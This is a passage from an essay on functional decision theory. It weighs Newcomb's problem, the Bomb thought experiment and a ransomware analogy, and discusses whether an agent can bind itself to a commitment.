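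A pragmatic FDT agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for parts of the world that probably match its own decision process, using ordinary methods such as comparing code or testing many inputs. For each possible match, it finds the policy that would be best if the match were real, and weighs the result by the probability that it is. It departs from CDT only if doing so gives higher expected utility.

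In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the agent gives probability p to the predictor's model matching its own process, and box B has an even chance of being full if the model doesn't match. One-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $500,000(1 − p). If the probability that B is full is also 1/2 under CDT, taking both boxes has an expected value of $501,000, so the agent takes one box when p is above 1/500.

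The agent takes both boxes if the predictor only checks for a gene, because nobody has seen the gene change with the decision. In a longer copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, omnizoid objects to treating simulations and genes differently. He imagines a gene test and a simulation that always give the same prediction, each 99.9% accurate, and argues that your choice shouldn't depend on which one the predictor used.

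Readers replied that FDT would recommend two-boxing whether the predictor uses a gene test or a simulation. If the simulation agrees with the gene even when your choice doesn't, its output depends on the gene, not on your decision procedure. This seems a good defense of FDT. Someone who one-boxes because she may be the simulation needs a different answer. She can reply that a simulation creates someone she could be and a gene test doesn't, even if the two always make the same prediction.

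The July post also describes an agent clever enough to detect whether it is in a simulation. Its best policy is to take one box if it is simulated and both if it is real. The commenter's reply about consciousness raises the same danger for the predictor, because people who could use the difference between their real and simulated selves to guide their choices could get both the $1,000,000 and the $1,000.

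### The cost of a policy

The post also gives a separate defense of taking Left in Bomb, starting with the note. If the predictor writes the note before running the simulation, it can't tell you anything about the result. To leave an informative note, she has to work out what you would do on reading it. This favors the version of Bomb in which the simulation also sees the note, where you may be unable to tell whether you are the real person or the simulation.

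The post uses the term "counterfactual predictor" for someone who predicts what you would do in a situation that may never arise, and treats such a predictor as another player in a game. It compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, and the company must then pay or suffer a large loss. If unpaid attacks are costly for the criminal, he will attack only companies that he expects to pay, so he will almost never attack a company that would refuse. When he does so by mistake, the company refuses and loses its data, and the post calls this loss the price of a policy.

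The analogy makes refusal look less strange, but the criminal has a reason to avoid companies that refuse, whereas Bomb gives the predictor no motive. A real company may also expect more attacks, so refusing now could protect it later. In Bomb, you know that nobody will ever predict your actions again. The post's complaint that setting a terrible death against $100 distorts people's intuitions is fair, but lowering the stakes wouldn't give you a future in which the policy helps you.

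A company also has the same interests before and after the attack, whereas the person in front of the bomb may not share the interests of the person who would have gained from the policy. If she is indexically selfish and real, she suffers all of the harm. The post doesn't address the objection that a simulated self wouldn't care about the real one, and the analogy doesn't resolve it, because nobody inside a company has to wonder whether they are its simulation.

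According to the post, critics of FDT judge the branch in which the bomb is there, its defenders judge the policy, and the word "rational" doesn't settle who is correct. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* takes a related approach, treating Left as a commitment rather than a way to change the past.

If taking Left is a commitment, someone has to be able to make it. A reader of omnizoid's essay raised this difficulty with an example about hiring someone who might steal from you. Defenders of FDT suppose that a follower of CDT has no way to bind himself not to steal, so you don't hire him. But they also suppose that he could decide to follow FDT, which would bind him. The reader asked why he could do that if he can't bind himself in any other way.
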